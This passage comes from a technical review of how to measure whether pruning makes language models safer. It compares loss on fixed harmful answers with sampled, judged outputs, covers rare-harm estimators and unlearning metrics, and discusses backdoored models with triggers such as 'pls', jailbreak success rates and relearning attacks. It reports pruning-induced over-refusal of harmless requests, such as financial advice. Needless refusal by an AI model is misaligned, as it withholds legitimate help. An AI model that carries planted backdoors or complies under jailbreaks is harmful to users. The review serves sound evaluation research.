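General ability fell modestly. TriviaQA accuracy went from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen. Average accuracy on other benchmarks fell by four or five points. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 6.8 to 7.1 and from 5.2 to 5.6, an increase of less than 0.08 nats per token in each case.

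These figures don't show how pruning affected answers to questions about money. Orgad and colleagues wrote harmless requests for financial advice, modelled on examples from HEx-PHI, because safety training teaches models to refuse some requests in this area.

| Model | Refused, before and after | Apologised, before and after | Long answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.3% → 70.1% | 0% → 0% | 86.4% → 12.1% |
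| Qwen2.5 14B | 0% → 1.4% | 0% → 73.0% | 98.7% → 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0% → 0.5% | 0% → 45.9% | 98.8% → 89.7% |

Llama mostly stopped answering, while the Qwen models apologised and then usually answered anyway. A developer who checked only the loss on harmful answers and perplexity on Wikipedia would have shipped a Llama model that refuses most requests for ordinary financial advice.

Pruning also made the models refuse to discuss harm. The smaller Qwen refused 1% of requests to explain why something was harmful before pruning and 99% after. To test whether the models could still explain harm, the researchers supplied neutral or helpful openings for their answers. They conclude that the models could still recognise and explain harm almost as well as before. The Llama results support this well for explanation, where quality fell from 4.6 to 4.2 out of 5, but less well for recognition, because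 the pruned model labelled 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%.

### What a loss could not have shown

With refusals disabled and an opening supplied, some pruned models repeated a single letter or looped through a garbled sentence about not giving advice. The loss on a fixed harmful answer does not distinguish this output from a clear refusal.

The most informative outputs came from a recovery experiment in which Orgad and colleagues trained the original and pruned models on 30 harmful examples, then tested them with and without a supplied opening. The training partly restored the pruned models' ability to give harmful answers, so the pruning had not erased the knowledge behind them. An attacker with access to the weights could do the same. A high loss measured before such training does not show how quickly the training would lower it.

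The restored answers were often less useful than they looked. Some had the numbered steps and vocabulary of a harmful answer but contained nothing a reader could use. Others stopped before giving any detail. One response to a request for exploitative fiction recommended a published novel instead. Another, from the pruned Llama, condemned genocide in response to a request for a poem praising it.

StrongREJECT scores often did not reflect these differences. The poem condemning genocide scored 0.47, higher than the 0.36 for the original model's poem praising genocide. The researchers therefore had a second model rate, from 1 to 10, how useful each answer would be to a malicious person beyond what the supplied opening already contained. Half of the answers from each unpruned model scored 9 or more. The pruned models had more scores between 1 and 4 than the unpruned models did.

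Loss would probably be a poor measure for the empty answers too. A model that has learned the layout and vocabulary of harmful instructions will predict most tokens of real instructions well, since only a few tokens carry the dangerous details. Its average loss on real instructions could be low even if it would get those details wrong when writing on its own, which would make the model look more dangerous than it is.

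### Choosing weights without the gradient

*Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, the Mistral study mentioned earlier, has the same goal but uses no gradients. Si and colleagues sampled answers from the model, had Llama Guard 4 label them safe or unsafe, and selected a varied set of each. They then computed each weight's Wanda score on both sets, counting only the answer tokens, and divided the unsafe score by the safe score. The ratio is high for weights that are more active during unsafe text.

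The software then finds the part of the network with the highest ratios, removes 10% of that part's weights, recomputes the scores and repeats until it has removed at least 3% of the model, thousands of times the share that B-TAP removes. This process takes 455 seconds for Mistral-7B on 18 GB of graphics memory.

This simple procedure does not use the loss. Beam search, a more elaborate one, follows several sequences of prunings at once and compares them by their loss on safe and unsafe answers. (The paper defines the comparison as safe loss minus unsafe loss and states that the search keeps the highest values, although its stated aim requires the lowest.) Because the loss helps select the prunings, beam search has a milder form of B-TAP's circularity. The rise in loss on unsafe answers described earlier would be somewhat better evidence if it also appeared with the simple procedure.

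For Mistral-7B, unsafe answers fell from 137 to 7. The published rates and three samples per request imply a total of 600 answers to 200 requests. All seven remaining unsafe answers were misinformation. The table shows beam search on several models. The harmless requests looked suspicious, and another model rated usefulness from 1 to 10.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused | Usefulness |
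|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 22.8% → 1.17% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral Nemo (12B) | 24.2% → 4.33% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral Small (23B) | 15.8% → 3.83% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |
| Gemma 7B | 5.67% → 1.00% | 42.5% → 65.0% | 7.35 → 6.48 |
| Llama 3 8B, safety weakened by fine-tuning | 20.2% → 3.67% | 43.0% → 24.3% | 8.61 → 7.13 |

The reductions hold across model families, but usefulness fell in every model. Needless refusals rose in all but one model and doubled in Mistral-7B. The drop in Mistral-7B's loss on refusals, which looked like a good sign earlier, would also appear in a model that had started refusing indiscriminately, so it needs checking against harmless requests.

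Pruning made automated attacks less successful but did not stop them. Four attacks succeeded against Mistral-7B between 46% and 54% of the time before pruning, and between 1% and 22% of the time after. One of them still succeeded against the pruned Llama 43% of the time. Si and colleagues did not report a test with refusals disabled, the condition in which B-TAP left the most harm, so the two methods can't be ranked.

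Their definition of an unsafe answer may make the pruned models look safer than they are. An answer counts as unsafe only if Llama Guard flags it and it contains no phrase from a list that includes apologies and words such as "illegal" and "unethical". An answer that warns the user that something is illegal and then explains how to do it would therefore count as safe. Pruning that adds such warnings would lower the unsafe rate even if the model still gave as much harmful help. Llama Guard also misses some harmful text. Meta reports that it catches 69% of unsafe text in the company's own test.

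Another problem is that Si and colleagues chose weights using answers limited to 50 tokens. That is a few sentences, enough for an opening and perhaps a first step, so weights that matter mainly for technical details later in an answer would get no special attention. Worse, if a model starts with harmless background and turns dangerous in the second paragraph, the truncated answer would be labeled "safe", and the method would treat the weights that produced it as worth keeping. The paper gives no general length for the test answers, but if they were equally short, the 1.17% would also leave out harm that starts late.

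## Can token probabilities estimate how often a model would produce harm?

Harmful-continuation loss depends on the probability of one answer, but the risk to users depends on the harmful probability mass, the total probability of all harmful answers. Plain sampling estimates this total, though it can take thousands of answers to find rare harm. Several recent methods use token probabilities to estimate it with less computation. The studies that introduced the methods below did not test them on pruned models, so any conclusion about pruning is an inference.

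### Adding up the branches of a tree

Kapoor and colleagues build a tree of the likeliest ways a model could continue a request, and call the method bounded continuation analysis. At each step, the software ranks the possible next tokens by probability. It keeps tokens from the top until their combined probability reaches a threshold $\alpha$ or their number reaches a cap $k$. Each kept token starts a branch, and the software repeats the step on every branch until it is $L$ tokens long. A judge then labels the text at each end of the tree as harmful or safe. The estimate is the total probability of the harmful ends:

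$$H_{\alpha,k,L}(x) = \sum_{\substack{y \in \text{ends of the tree} \\ J(x,y)=1}} p(y \mid x)$$

The rule for keeping tokens comes from *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025), which proposes it for checks on bias, copyright violations and text quality. Kapoor and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.99, $k$ to 2 and $L$ to 8, so the tree has at most $2^8 = 256$ leaves.

The software assigns the probability of dropped tokens to a state called "unknown" instead of redistributing it among the kept tokens, so each endpoint keeps the probability the model gives it. If the judge's labels are correct, the total probability of the harmful endpoints is a lower bound on the true probability of harmful output, and adding the unknown probability gives an upper bound.

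Here is an invented tree of depth two for the request about breaking into a neighbour's house. The first token is "I" with probability 0.7 or "Wait" with probability 0.2, and the software drops the remaining 0.1 of the probability.

| First two tokens | Probability | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't" | 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595 | Safe |
| "I would" | 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.070 | Safe |
| "Wait until" | 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.120 | Harmful |
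| "Wait till" | 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.060 | Harmful |
| Dropped | 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.155 | Unknown |

Greedy decoding produces "I can't", but the total probability of harmful continuations is between 0.18 and 0.335. Suppose pruning makes "till" more likely than "until", so that after "Wait", "till" has probability 0.85 and "until" has 0.05. The loss on "Wait until" rises by 2.5 nats, which looks like an improvement in safety. The harmful probability counted in the tree stays at 0.18, because the tree includes both wordings.

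### How well the tree predicts harmful answers

Kapoor and colleagues tested four open-weight chat models on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Under greedy decoding, no model gave a harmful answer. The trees showed large differences between them:

| Model | Harmful mass, unaltered requests | Rank correlation with sampled harm |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.002 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.004 | 0.72 |
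| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.004 | 0.73 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.211 | 0.61 |

The last column comes from a separate check, in which the researchers put 30 of the requests into 18 jailbreak templates, making 540 prompts per model, and sampled 100 answers to each prompt. Prompts with a higher harmful mass tended to get more harmful answers, even after a regression accounted for differences between requests and between templates. A different judge labelled the sampled answers, so one judge repeating its mistakes does not explain the agreement.

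The correlations show that the method ranks prompts fairly well, but not that a mass of 0.2 means 20 harmful answers in 100. All 540 prompts contained a jailbreak, so nobody has checked the masses for unaltered requests against sampled answers. Sampling from Mistral would be a simple test, because its mass of 0.211 implies that about one answer in five is harmful.

That test would be useful because eight tokens are often less than a sentence, so the judge has to guess what would follow. In the invented tree, "I would" could lead to "I would never help with that" or to "I would wait until they leave". For a reasoning model, all 256 branches might contain only the first words of its thinking.

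The tree also omits the probability of the branches it drops. If the kept tokens reach the 99% threshold at all eight steps, the tree covers at least $0.99^8$, or 92.3%, of the probability. This bound doesn't hold if the two-token cap applies before the threshold is reached. If the top two tokens together have a probability of 0.8 at each step, the tree covers only 17%.

Even in the guaranteed case, up to 7.7% of the probability can be missing, which is far more than the total probability of harmful answers measured in three of the four models. When the first token of a refusal has a probability above 0.99, the software keeps only that token and drops every answer that starts differently. The tree is therefore poorly suited to measuring the rare failures of a model that nearly always refuses. It also needs the model's full next-token probabilities, which companies rarely provide for closed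 models.

### Sampling from a more harmful copy

Importance sampling can measure rarer harm. The evaluator alters a copy of the model so that it answers harmfully more often, samples from the copy, and corrects for the alteration. With $p$ for the model under test and $c$ for the copy, the estimate from $n$ answers is

$$\hat{P}(H \mid x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{c(y_i \mid x)}\, J(x, y_i)$$

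If the copy was 1,000 times more likely than the model to write a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of an answer. On average, the estimate equals the total probability that the model gives to harmful answers, provided the copy can write every harmful answer that the model can.

The evaluator gets both probabilities by teacher forcing, and the logarithm of their ratio is the total loss under the copy minus the total loss under the model. Harmful-continuation loss is therefore one of the two quantities needed for this estimate. It can help estimate a rate here because the evaluator also knows how likely the copy was to write each text. The earlier derivation of a lower bound on harmful mass used the same average, then applied Jensen's inequality to get a looser bound.

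*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* makes its copies by steering, or adding a vector to the model's internal activity while it writes. The vector weakens refusal, but too much steering produces answers the original model would hardly ever write, which makes the ratios vary widely. To limit this, the software can blend the copy's next-token probabilities with the original's, or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. After the switch, both models give the remaining tokens the same probability, so only the opening affects the ratio.

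The researchers compared estimates from 1,000 steered samples with the harmful rate in 10,000 unsteered samples, for five chat models and 313 requests. The estimates mostly matched the measured rates. Steering needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to reach the same accuracy, and 500 steered samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. The comparison left out requests for which the 10,000 unsteered samples contained no harmful answer, so it does not validate the smallest estimates.

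Rewording a request often changed the estimate by several orders of magnitude. Another model wrote 25 paraphrases of each request that kept the meaning and were not designed as attacks. For Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobia rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 0.19 with the worst paraphrase. So a precise estimate for one wording is weak evidence about what users who word the request differently will get.

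Steering requires examples of the behaviour, which are hard to collect if it almost never happens. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) instead train the weights of a copy of the model. The training rewards a signal related to the rare event, such as a higher probability for a certain word, and penalises the copy for drifting from the original. They tested more than 300 events in GPT-2 Small and a Gemma 2 model with 2.6 billion parameters. The events were certain tokens appearing or a high profanity score, not harmful answers as such, because the probabilities of token events can be calculated precisely.

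Some events had a probability of one in a billion, which plain sampling would need about 100 billion answers to measure to within 10%. For events rarer than one in ten million, the new method was on average more than 800 times as efficient, even after counting the training of the copy. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of GPT-2 estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) of the true probability. Such estimates are good for events this rare, but too coarse to show whether pruning halved the risk.

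The worst errors occur when the copy has learned to write one kind of harmful answer but the model usually writes another. Most samples then miss the second kind, and the estimate is too low. The samples look consistent with each other, so the evaluator sees no sign of the error. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a random walk through whole answers instead of a copy, changing part of the text at each step. When Yang and colleagues tried this method on their own events, it found no examples of any event rarer than about one in 100,000.

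### Rare outputs across many prompts

The methods so far fix the prompt and consider the different answers a model might give. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) instead drew prompts at random and asked how often a chosen token would be the model's top prediction. The models had only one, two or four layers, and the prompts were random strings of tokens, such as fragments of Python code. The true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton measured them with about 4.3 billion random prompts, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

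Two methods used importance sampling, searching for prompts that produce the token. A third, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the model's last internal vector into two parts, treats them as independent, and recombines parts from different prompts. From $n$ prompts it gets $n^2$ artificial vectors and counts how many would produce the token, so it doesn't need to find a prompt that does. The importance sampling methods did better, and all three beat plain sampling. But Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that avoid the search, because examples of a behaviour can be practically impossible to find even when its probability is easy to estimate. For example, if a model scrambled its input with a secure hash function, nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the output as random would give the right probability.

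The ranking depends on how one scores the errors. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $\hat{p}$, Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss:

$$\frac{p}{\hat{p}} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat{p}} - 1$$

An estimate ten times too low receives a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high receives a penalty of 1.4. An estimate of zero would receive an infinite penalty, and some methods often returned zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities.

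Someone evaluating a new model doesn't know the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, rescored the same methods with a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero and needs no such adjustment. The importance-sampling estimates often collapsed to zero for the rarest tokens, while quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method moves a set of internal vectors towards the rare output in stages and multiplies together the shares that reach each stage. It did best, or nearly so, when over- and underestimates were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition did best because of its upward bias. For safety work, the most dangerous of these errors is an estimate of zero from a search that failed to find the rare output.

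### Forecasting the riskiest request

A developer may be able to test 1,000 requests before release and then receive millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the highest probability of harm among many requests from a small sample of them. They generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In the main experiment, the probability for each request was that of one fixed harmful sentence, so its negative logarithm is the total harmful-continuation loss. Their forecast assumes that the lowest loss to expect among $n$ requests follows a power law:

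$$-\log p_{\max}(n) \approx C\, n^{-a}$$

They fitted the constants $C$ and $a$ to the ten riskiest requests in the sample. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts came within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. Forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumes a log-normal distribution.

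These results concern the probability of one exact sentence, so the same instructions in a different word order would not count, as Jones and colleagues point out. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 to 500 answers to each request and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The average error was lower, at 0.17 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 1.5), but the two errors are not directly comparable because this experiment used larger probabilities and fewer requests. The experiment still suggests that the forecasts can work for a measure closer to behaviour, although an answer can contain the keyword and be useless.

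### Upper limits from plain samples

Plain sampling does not use token probabilities at all, but it can provide a guarantee. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, sample $n$ answers, count the $S$ that are harmful or reveal something the model should have forgotten, and compute an upper limit on the true rate. At 95% confidence, the limit is

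$$B(0.95;\; S+1,\; n-S)$$

where $B$ is a quantile of the beta distribution. With $S = 0$ this gives the limit of about $3/n$ used earlier. Ten harmful answers in 1,024 give a limit of about 1.65%. If the judge gives scores instead of yes-or-no labels, Scholten and colleagues use a different bound on the share of answers above any chosen score. It holds for all scores at once but is looser, and with 1,024 samples it cannot fall below 3.8% even if every answer is harmless.

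They applied the yes-or-no limit to a version of Llama 2 that its developers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The training appeared to have worked under greedy decoding, but for 38% of the questions the upper limit on the rate of correct answers was above 10%. Three open-weight models also looked less toxic on JailbreakBench requests under greedy decoding than under sampling. *Leak@k* (2025) objects that an average rate per answer understates the risk from a user who keeps asking.

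### What the estimates cost

These are rough costs for one request, assuming answers of 200 tokens:

| Method | Next-token predictions | Judge calls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on one harmful answer | 200, in one pass | 0 | Probability of that text |
| Tree with two branches and depth eight | Up to 255, in eight batches | Up to 256 | Lower limit on harmful mass, judged from openings |
| 100 plain samples | 20,000 | 100 | Harmful rate, if it is above a few percent |
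| 500 samples from a steered copy | 100,000, plus 500 scoring passes | 500 | Harmful rate down to about one in 10,000 |

The loss takes by far the least computation, but it does not measure how often the model produces harm. The tree needs little computation from the model under test, though it can need more judge calls than 100 plain samples. Plain sampling is the best choice when harm is common, because it makes no assumption about which answers matter and the judge reads complete answers. The steered copy is worth using when harm is rare, because plain sampling would need 5,000 to 10,000 samples for the same accuracy, but someone has to build and tune the copy.

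### Before and after pruning

As with attack success rates, the original and pruned models must get the same requests and settings. Evaluators who use trees should also report the unknown mass for each model, because pruning can spread probability over more tokens, leaving more of it outside the tree. Suppose the harmful mass in the invented tree falls from 0.18 to 0.10 while the unknown mass rises from 0.155 to 0.40. The true harmful mass was between 0.18 and 0.335 before pruning and is between 0.10 and 0.50 after it, so it may have risen. The tree shows a definite improvement only if the harmful and unknown mass after pruning add up to less than the harmful mass before. The judge also needs a third label for incoherent text, like the one Elluru and colleagues used for pruned LLaVA.

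With importance sampling, it is tempting to take one set of harmful answers from a copy of the original model and score it under both models. Some of the sampling error then cancels out. But if the pruned model expresses harm in other words, the copy may rarely write them, and the estimate for the pruned model will probably be too low. The evaluator can instead make a copy of each model, draw half the answers from each copy, and divide by the average of the two copies' probabilities:

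$$\frac{p(y \mid x)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left[c_{\text{original}}(y \mid x) + c_{\text{pruned}}(y \mid x)\right]}$$

Here $p$ is the original model for one estimate and the pruned model for the other. An answer that either model generates often can no longer get a very large weight.

Steering may not work on a pruned model. When Orgad and colleagues disabled refusals in their pruned models, some of the models wrote incoherent text. A steered copy that writes mostly nonsense will give few harmful answers and an estimate near zero, whether or not the pruned model is safe. The evaluator should check how often each steered copy answers harmfully before trusting a low estimate. She can also test the estimates directly by sampling from the pruned model, without steering, on the requests and paraphrases with the highest estimated risk after pruning. If the estimate for one of them is 1%, 1,000 samples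 should contain about ten harmful answers.

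## Which kind of measure holds up when the truth is known?

When loss and a judge give conflicting results for a pruned model, an evaluator can't tell which is wrong unless she already knows how the model behaves. Unlearning researchers can avoid this problem by training some models with a set of facts and others without it, then checking which measures distinguish the two groups.

These tests concern facts rather than harmful behaviour after pruning, and they mostly use a model with 1 billion parameters. They are useful here because they compare the probability a model assigns to a fixed text with the content of the text it generates, and the researchers know the models' history.

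### Sixty models with and without the facts

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested 12 measures this way. The facts came from TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about 200 fictional authors, so a model can only know the answers if it was trained on them. They chose 400 of the questions and trained 60 copies of Llama 3.2 1B. Thirty copies learned the facts from the original answers, from paraphrases or from biographies. The other thirty never saw the facts, but some were trained on wrong answers to the same questions or on biographies of celebrities, so a measure couldn't separate the two groups by format alone.

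A measure's faithfulness is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen model with the facts higher than a randomly chosen model without them. A perfect measure has a faithfulness of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

The probability measure is the reciprocal of the true answer's perplexity, so it is another form of the loss on a fixed text. Its faithfulness was 0.82, compared with 0.79 for a version of ROUGE, the word-overlap measure mentioned earlier, that also requires the words to appear in the same order. With 30 models in each group, each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.05 to 0.06 (calculated for this reference), so the difference is too small to favor either measure.

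Probability-based measures did better when they included a comparison. Truth ratio, which compares the probability of a correct answer with that of a similar wrong one, scored 0.95. A test of how well the loss separates the 400 answers from similar answers that no model had seen scored 0.93. Both results support measuring loss on harmful text against a baseline, as argued earlier.

### Extraction strength

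The measure with the best overall result, extraction strength, had a faithfulness of 0.92. The software gives the model more and more of the true answer until greedy decoding completes the rest exactly. If the answer has $T$ tokens and the model needs the first $k$ of them,

$$\mathrm{ES} = 1 - \frac{k}{T}$$

If a model given "Wait" continues with "until they leave", it needed one token out of four and scores 0.75.

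An evaluator can compute extraction strength without generating text. Greedy decoding completes the answer if and only if every remaining token is the model's top prediction given the true tokens before it, and one teacher-forced pass can check this. The loss uses the same pass, but extraction strength depends only on whether each token is the top prediction, not on how probable it is. If a token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, it is still the top prediction, so extraction strength stays the same while the loss rises.

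Applied to harmful answers, extraction strength could reveal an ability that a refusal hides. Suppose a model would recite a 100-token harmful answer perfectly, and pruning suppresses only the first token, as in model A earlier. The total loss rises by 10 nats, but extraction strength falls only from 1 to 0.99. But extraction strength handles rewording no better than the loss does. If the model prefers a synonym for the second-to-last word, the score drops to about 0.01.

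### Quantization and relearning

A measure can separate the two groups well and still give the wrong result for an unlearned model. Dorna and colleagues therefore collected about 400 unlearned models, made with eight methods, and looked for signs that models with low scores had kept knowledge they were meant to lose.

One test stores the weights in 4 bits each. This quantization adds no facts, so if a measure's score rises afterwards, the model probably still had knowledge that the measure had missed. With $m$ for the score before and $m'$ for the score after, a measure's robustness is

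$$Q = \min\left(\frac{m}{m'},\, 1\right)$$

The other test, relearning, trains the unlearned model on the forgotten facts for one pass through the data and does the same with a model that never knew them. If the unlearned model's score rises faster, it probably hadn't forgotten everything. With $\Delta_{\text{unl}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{new}}$ for the two rises,

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{new}}}{\Delta_{\text{unl}}},\, 1\right)$$

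The tests exclude models that lost more than 20% of their general usefulness and models that did not count as unlearned under the measure being tested. Each measure is therefore tested on a somewhat different set of models.

Probability scored 0.60 under quantization, far below ROUGE at 0.93. Under relearning, probability scored higher, at 0.70 against 0.48. The overall scores, which combine faithfulness and robustness by harmonic mean, were almost equal at 0.72 and 0.70.

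### Three ways to score the same change

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, object that these formulas penalise only rises. Quantization can also make a model write worse, which lowers ROUGE even if the model knows as much as before, and the original formula gives such a fall full marks. They propose formulas that penalise changes in both directions:

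$$Q = 1 - \frac{|m' - m|}{|m'| + |m|}, \qquad R = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{unl}} - \Delta_{\text{new}}|}{|\Delta_{\text{unl}}| + |\Delta_{\text{new}}|}$$

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MMUnlearning*, ran a similar test on the picture model LLaVA-1.5-7B. They first reverse the scale, so that a high score means the model has forgotten, and then divide the score after quantization by the score before it, again with a maximum of 1. This makes a large difference when scores are low, as they are after unlearning. Here is how the three formulas treat the same invented changes:

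| Knowledge score, before and after quantization | Original formula | Symmetric formula | Reversed scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 → 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| 0.10 → 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

A measure that rises by two-thirds looks poor by the first formula and excellent by the third. The published results need to be read with this in mind:

| Test | Measure | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
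|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text model, original formula | Probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| | ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| | Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Text model, symmetric formula | Probability | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.642 | 0.786 |
| | ROUGE | 0.722 | 0.934 | 0.203 | 0.456 |
| | Extraction strength | 0.891 | 0.970 | 0.770 | 0.875 |
| Picture model, reversed scale | Probability | 0.924 | 0.928 | 0.789 | 0.887 |
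| | ROUGE | 0.870 | 0.992 | 0.964 | 0.921 |

Probability's weakness under quantization almost disappears in the second test, but the new formula can explain only part of the change. When a score rises, an original robustness of $r$ becomes $2r/(1+r)$ under the symmetric formula, and when a score falls, the symmetric formula is stricter than the original. The new formula could therefore raise an average of 0.60 to at most 0.75. The rest of the increase to 0.924 probably comes from the choice of models. Dorna and colleagues quantized only models unlearned at a low learning rate, because quantization restores the most knowledge in those, while Lee and colleagues used 150 models with several learning rates.

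Probability's large overall lead in the second test comes mainly from relearning, where ROUGE scored only 0.203. Lee and colleagues explain that unlearned models quickly recovered the ability to write the answers, far faster than a model learning them for the first time. Yet ROUGE did very well under relearning in the picture test, and reversing the scale doesn't affect the relearning formula. One possible reason is that there was little to recover, since in a separate part of the picture study ROUGE was 0.242 for a model trained on the facts and 0.207 for one that had never seen them.

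Neither probability nor generated text is therefore the better measure on every test. Comparing probabilities isn't always better than using plain probability either. In the picture test, truth ratio had a faithfulness of 0.814, below the 0.924 for plain probability.

### Measuring inside the model

Lee and colleagues also introduce the Unlearning Depth Score, which tests for facts in a model's internal vectors. It needs three models: one trained on the facts, one trained without them, and the unlearned model under test.

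The software runs the true answer through the knowing model and records the log-probability of its key words, such as a name or a place. It then repeats the run, but at one layer it replaces the vectors used to predict those words with the corresponding vectors from the model that never learned the facts. If the log-probability drops by a large amount $a_l$, layer $l$ carries a lot of the knowledge. Next, the software makes the same replacement with vectors from the unlearned model and records the drop $b_l$. If the unlearned model still encodes the fact, the knowing model can read it from the borrowed vectors, and $b_l$ is small. The score for one fact is a weighted average over the layers where $a_l$ exceeds 0.05:

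$$\mathrm{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l a_l \cdot \mathrm{clip}(b_l / a_l,\, 0,\, 1)}{\sum_l a_l}$$

The clip function sets ratios below 0 to 0 and ratios above 1 to 1. A score of 0 means the fact is intact, and a score of 1 means it is as absent as in a model that never learned it.

The Unlearning Depth Score had a faithfulness of 0.971 and the best overall result, 0.951, of the 20 measures that Lee and colleagues compared. It still relies on the log-probability of a fixed text, but it measures that log-probability in a different model, one that knows the fact, so a change that affects only the unlearned model's final output can't hide the fact. In one example, where the answer was "historical fiction", a simpler method that decodes each layer's vectors directly into words rated the fact 80% erased. But the Unlearning Depth Score was 0.209, because the later layers of the model that knows the fact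 could still use the vectors.

Training a model to answer "I don't know" changed its internal vectors very little. One such model had an average score of 0.076, though its score on yes-or-no questions was 0.624.

A severely damaged model could also score high because, with clipping, vectors that are further from the knowing model than necessary count as perfect forgetting. Lee and colleagues recommend checking general usefulness alongside the score. The score also depends on short key words, and its 0-to-1 scale requires a model that never learned the facts. Neither has an obvious equivalent for harmful advice in general.

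### Low scores with the knowledge still there

Probability and ROUGE can both be close to zero while a model's answers still reveal what it was supposed to forget. Li and colleagues report this for an unlearned model that expressed the knowledge in different words, and truth ratio also failed to detect that knowledge. Using more than one measure doesn't help if they all depend on the same wording.

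Even small changes to test questions can expose the problem. When Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) made such changes in *Position*, a critique of unlearning benchmarks, some supposedly forgotten information came back, although the questions were still in ordinary English and on the same topic. They also warn that researchers can easily design methods around the test questions, especially when those questions are the only definition of what the model should forget.

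MANU, the one pruning method in the picture study, removes neurons that seem more important for the facts to be forgotten than for those to be kept. On the facts to be forgotten, pruning lowered the average probability of the true answers from 0.499 to 0.469, which would mean the model had forgotten a little, but raised the ROUGE score from 0.242 to 0.402, which would mean it knew more than before. Both conclusions are probably wrong. ROUGE also rose on the facts to be kept, from 0.231 to 0.430, which suggests that pruning changed how the model phrased its answers. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the facts to be forgotten hardly changed.

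### What a test for pruned models would need

An equivalent test for pruning needs models in which researchers have deliberately planted known harmful tendencies. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models that could serve as a starting point. Each has a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, and each configuration has a matching clean model trained without the backdoor examples. The base models have between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. In one version, the models learned to comply with harmful requests that contain the word "pls" and to refuse them otherwise.

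The training did not always work. In the most successful versions, the trigger raised the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 64% in OLMo 3 7B and from 23% to 82% in Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 13% to 22% in Qwen3 4B. A harmful tendency is thus harder to train into a model reliably than a fact, and researchers have to measure how strong it is.

Hughes and colleagues also pruned the backdoored models in five ways. Removing half the attention heads cut the average rate of harmful answers from about 21% to 10%, and removing half the feed-forward layers cut it to 7%. The models kept about three-quarters of their score on MMLU, a general knowledge test. A different backdoor makes a model write very negative text. Removing 90% of the weights raised the share of answers in which a judge found negative text from 46% to between 61% and 81%, even though MMLU scores had fallen to the level of guessing.

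They conclude that this backdoor survives pruning and sometimes grows stronger. But models this damaged may write nonsense that the judge mistakes for negativity. Pruning the clean models in the same way would help settle the question, because they should show the effect only if the judge is reacting to the damage.

Hughes and colleagues did not measure loss on harmful answers, but a researcher could do so with their models. She could prune backdoored and clean models in the same ways, then compute the loss on harmful answers with and without the trigger. These answers should come from a different source than the training examples, which a backdoored model may have memorised. She would also have to sample many answers from each pruned model and check some by hand, because pruning changes the planted tendency and she can no longer infer its strength from the training history.

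The loss would then have to pass two tests. It should distinguish backdoored models that still answer harmfully from clean ones, and among different prunings of the same model, it should rise most where harmful answers fell most. The second test matters more to a developer choosing between prunings. Some of the prunings should damage the model without making it safer, so that a measure that rises with damage alone does badly. A short round of fine-tuning on harmful data would also test relearning, which matters because the pruned models of Orgad and colleagues partly recovered their harmful abilities that way.

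Such a study would need more models than the 60 used for faithfulness. It would need several hundred models in each group to distinguish two measures that score 0.82 and 0.79 (calculated for this reference), and prunings of the same model would not count as fully independent.
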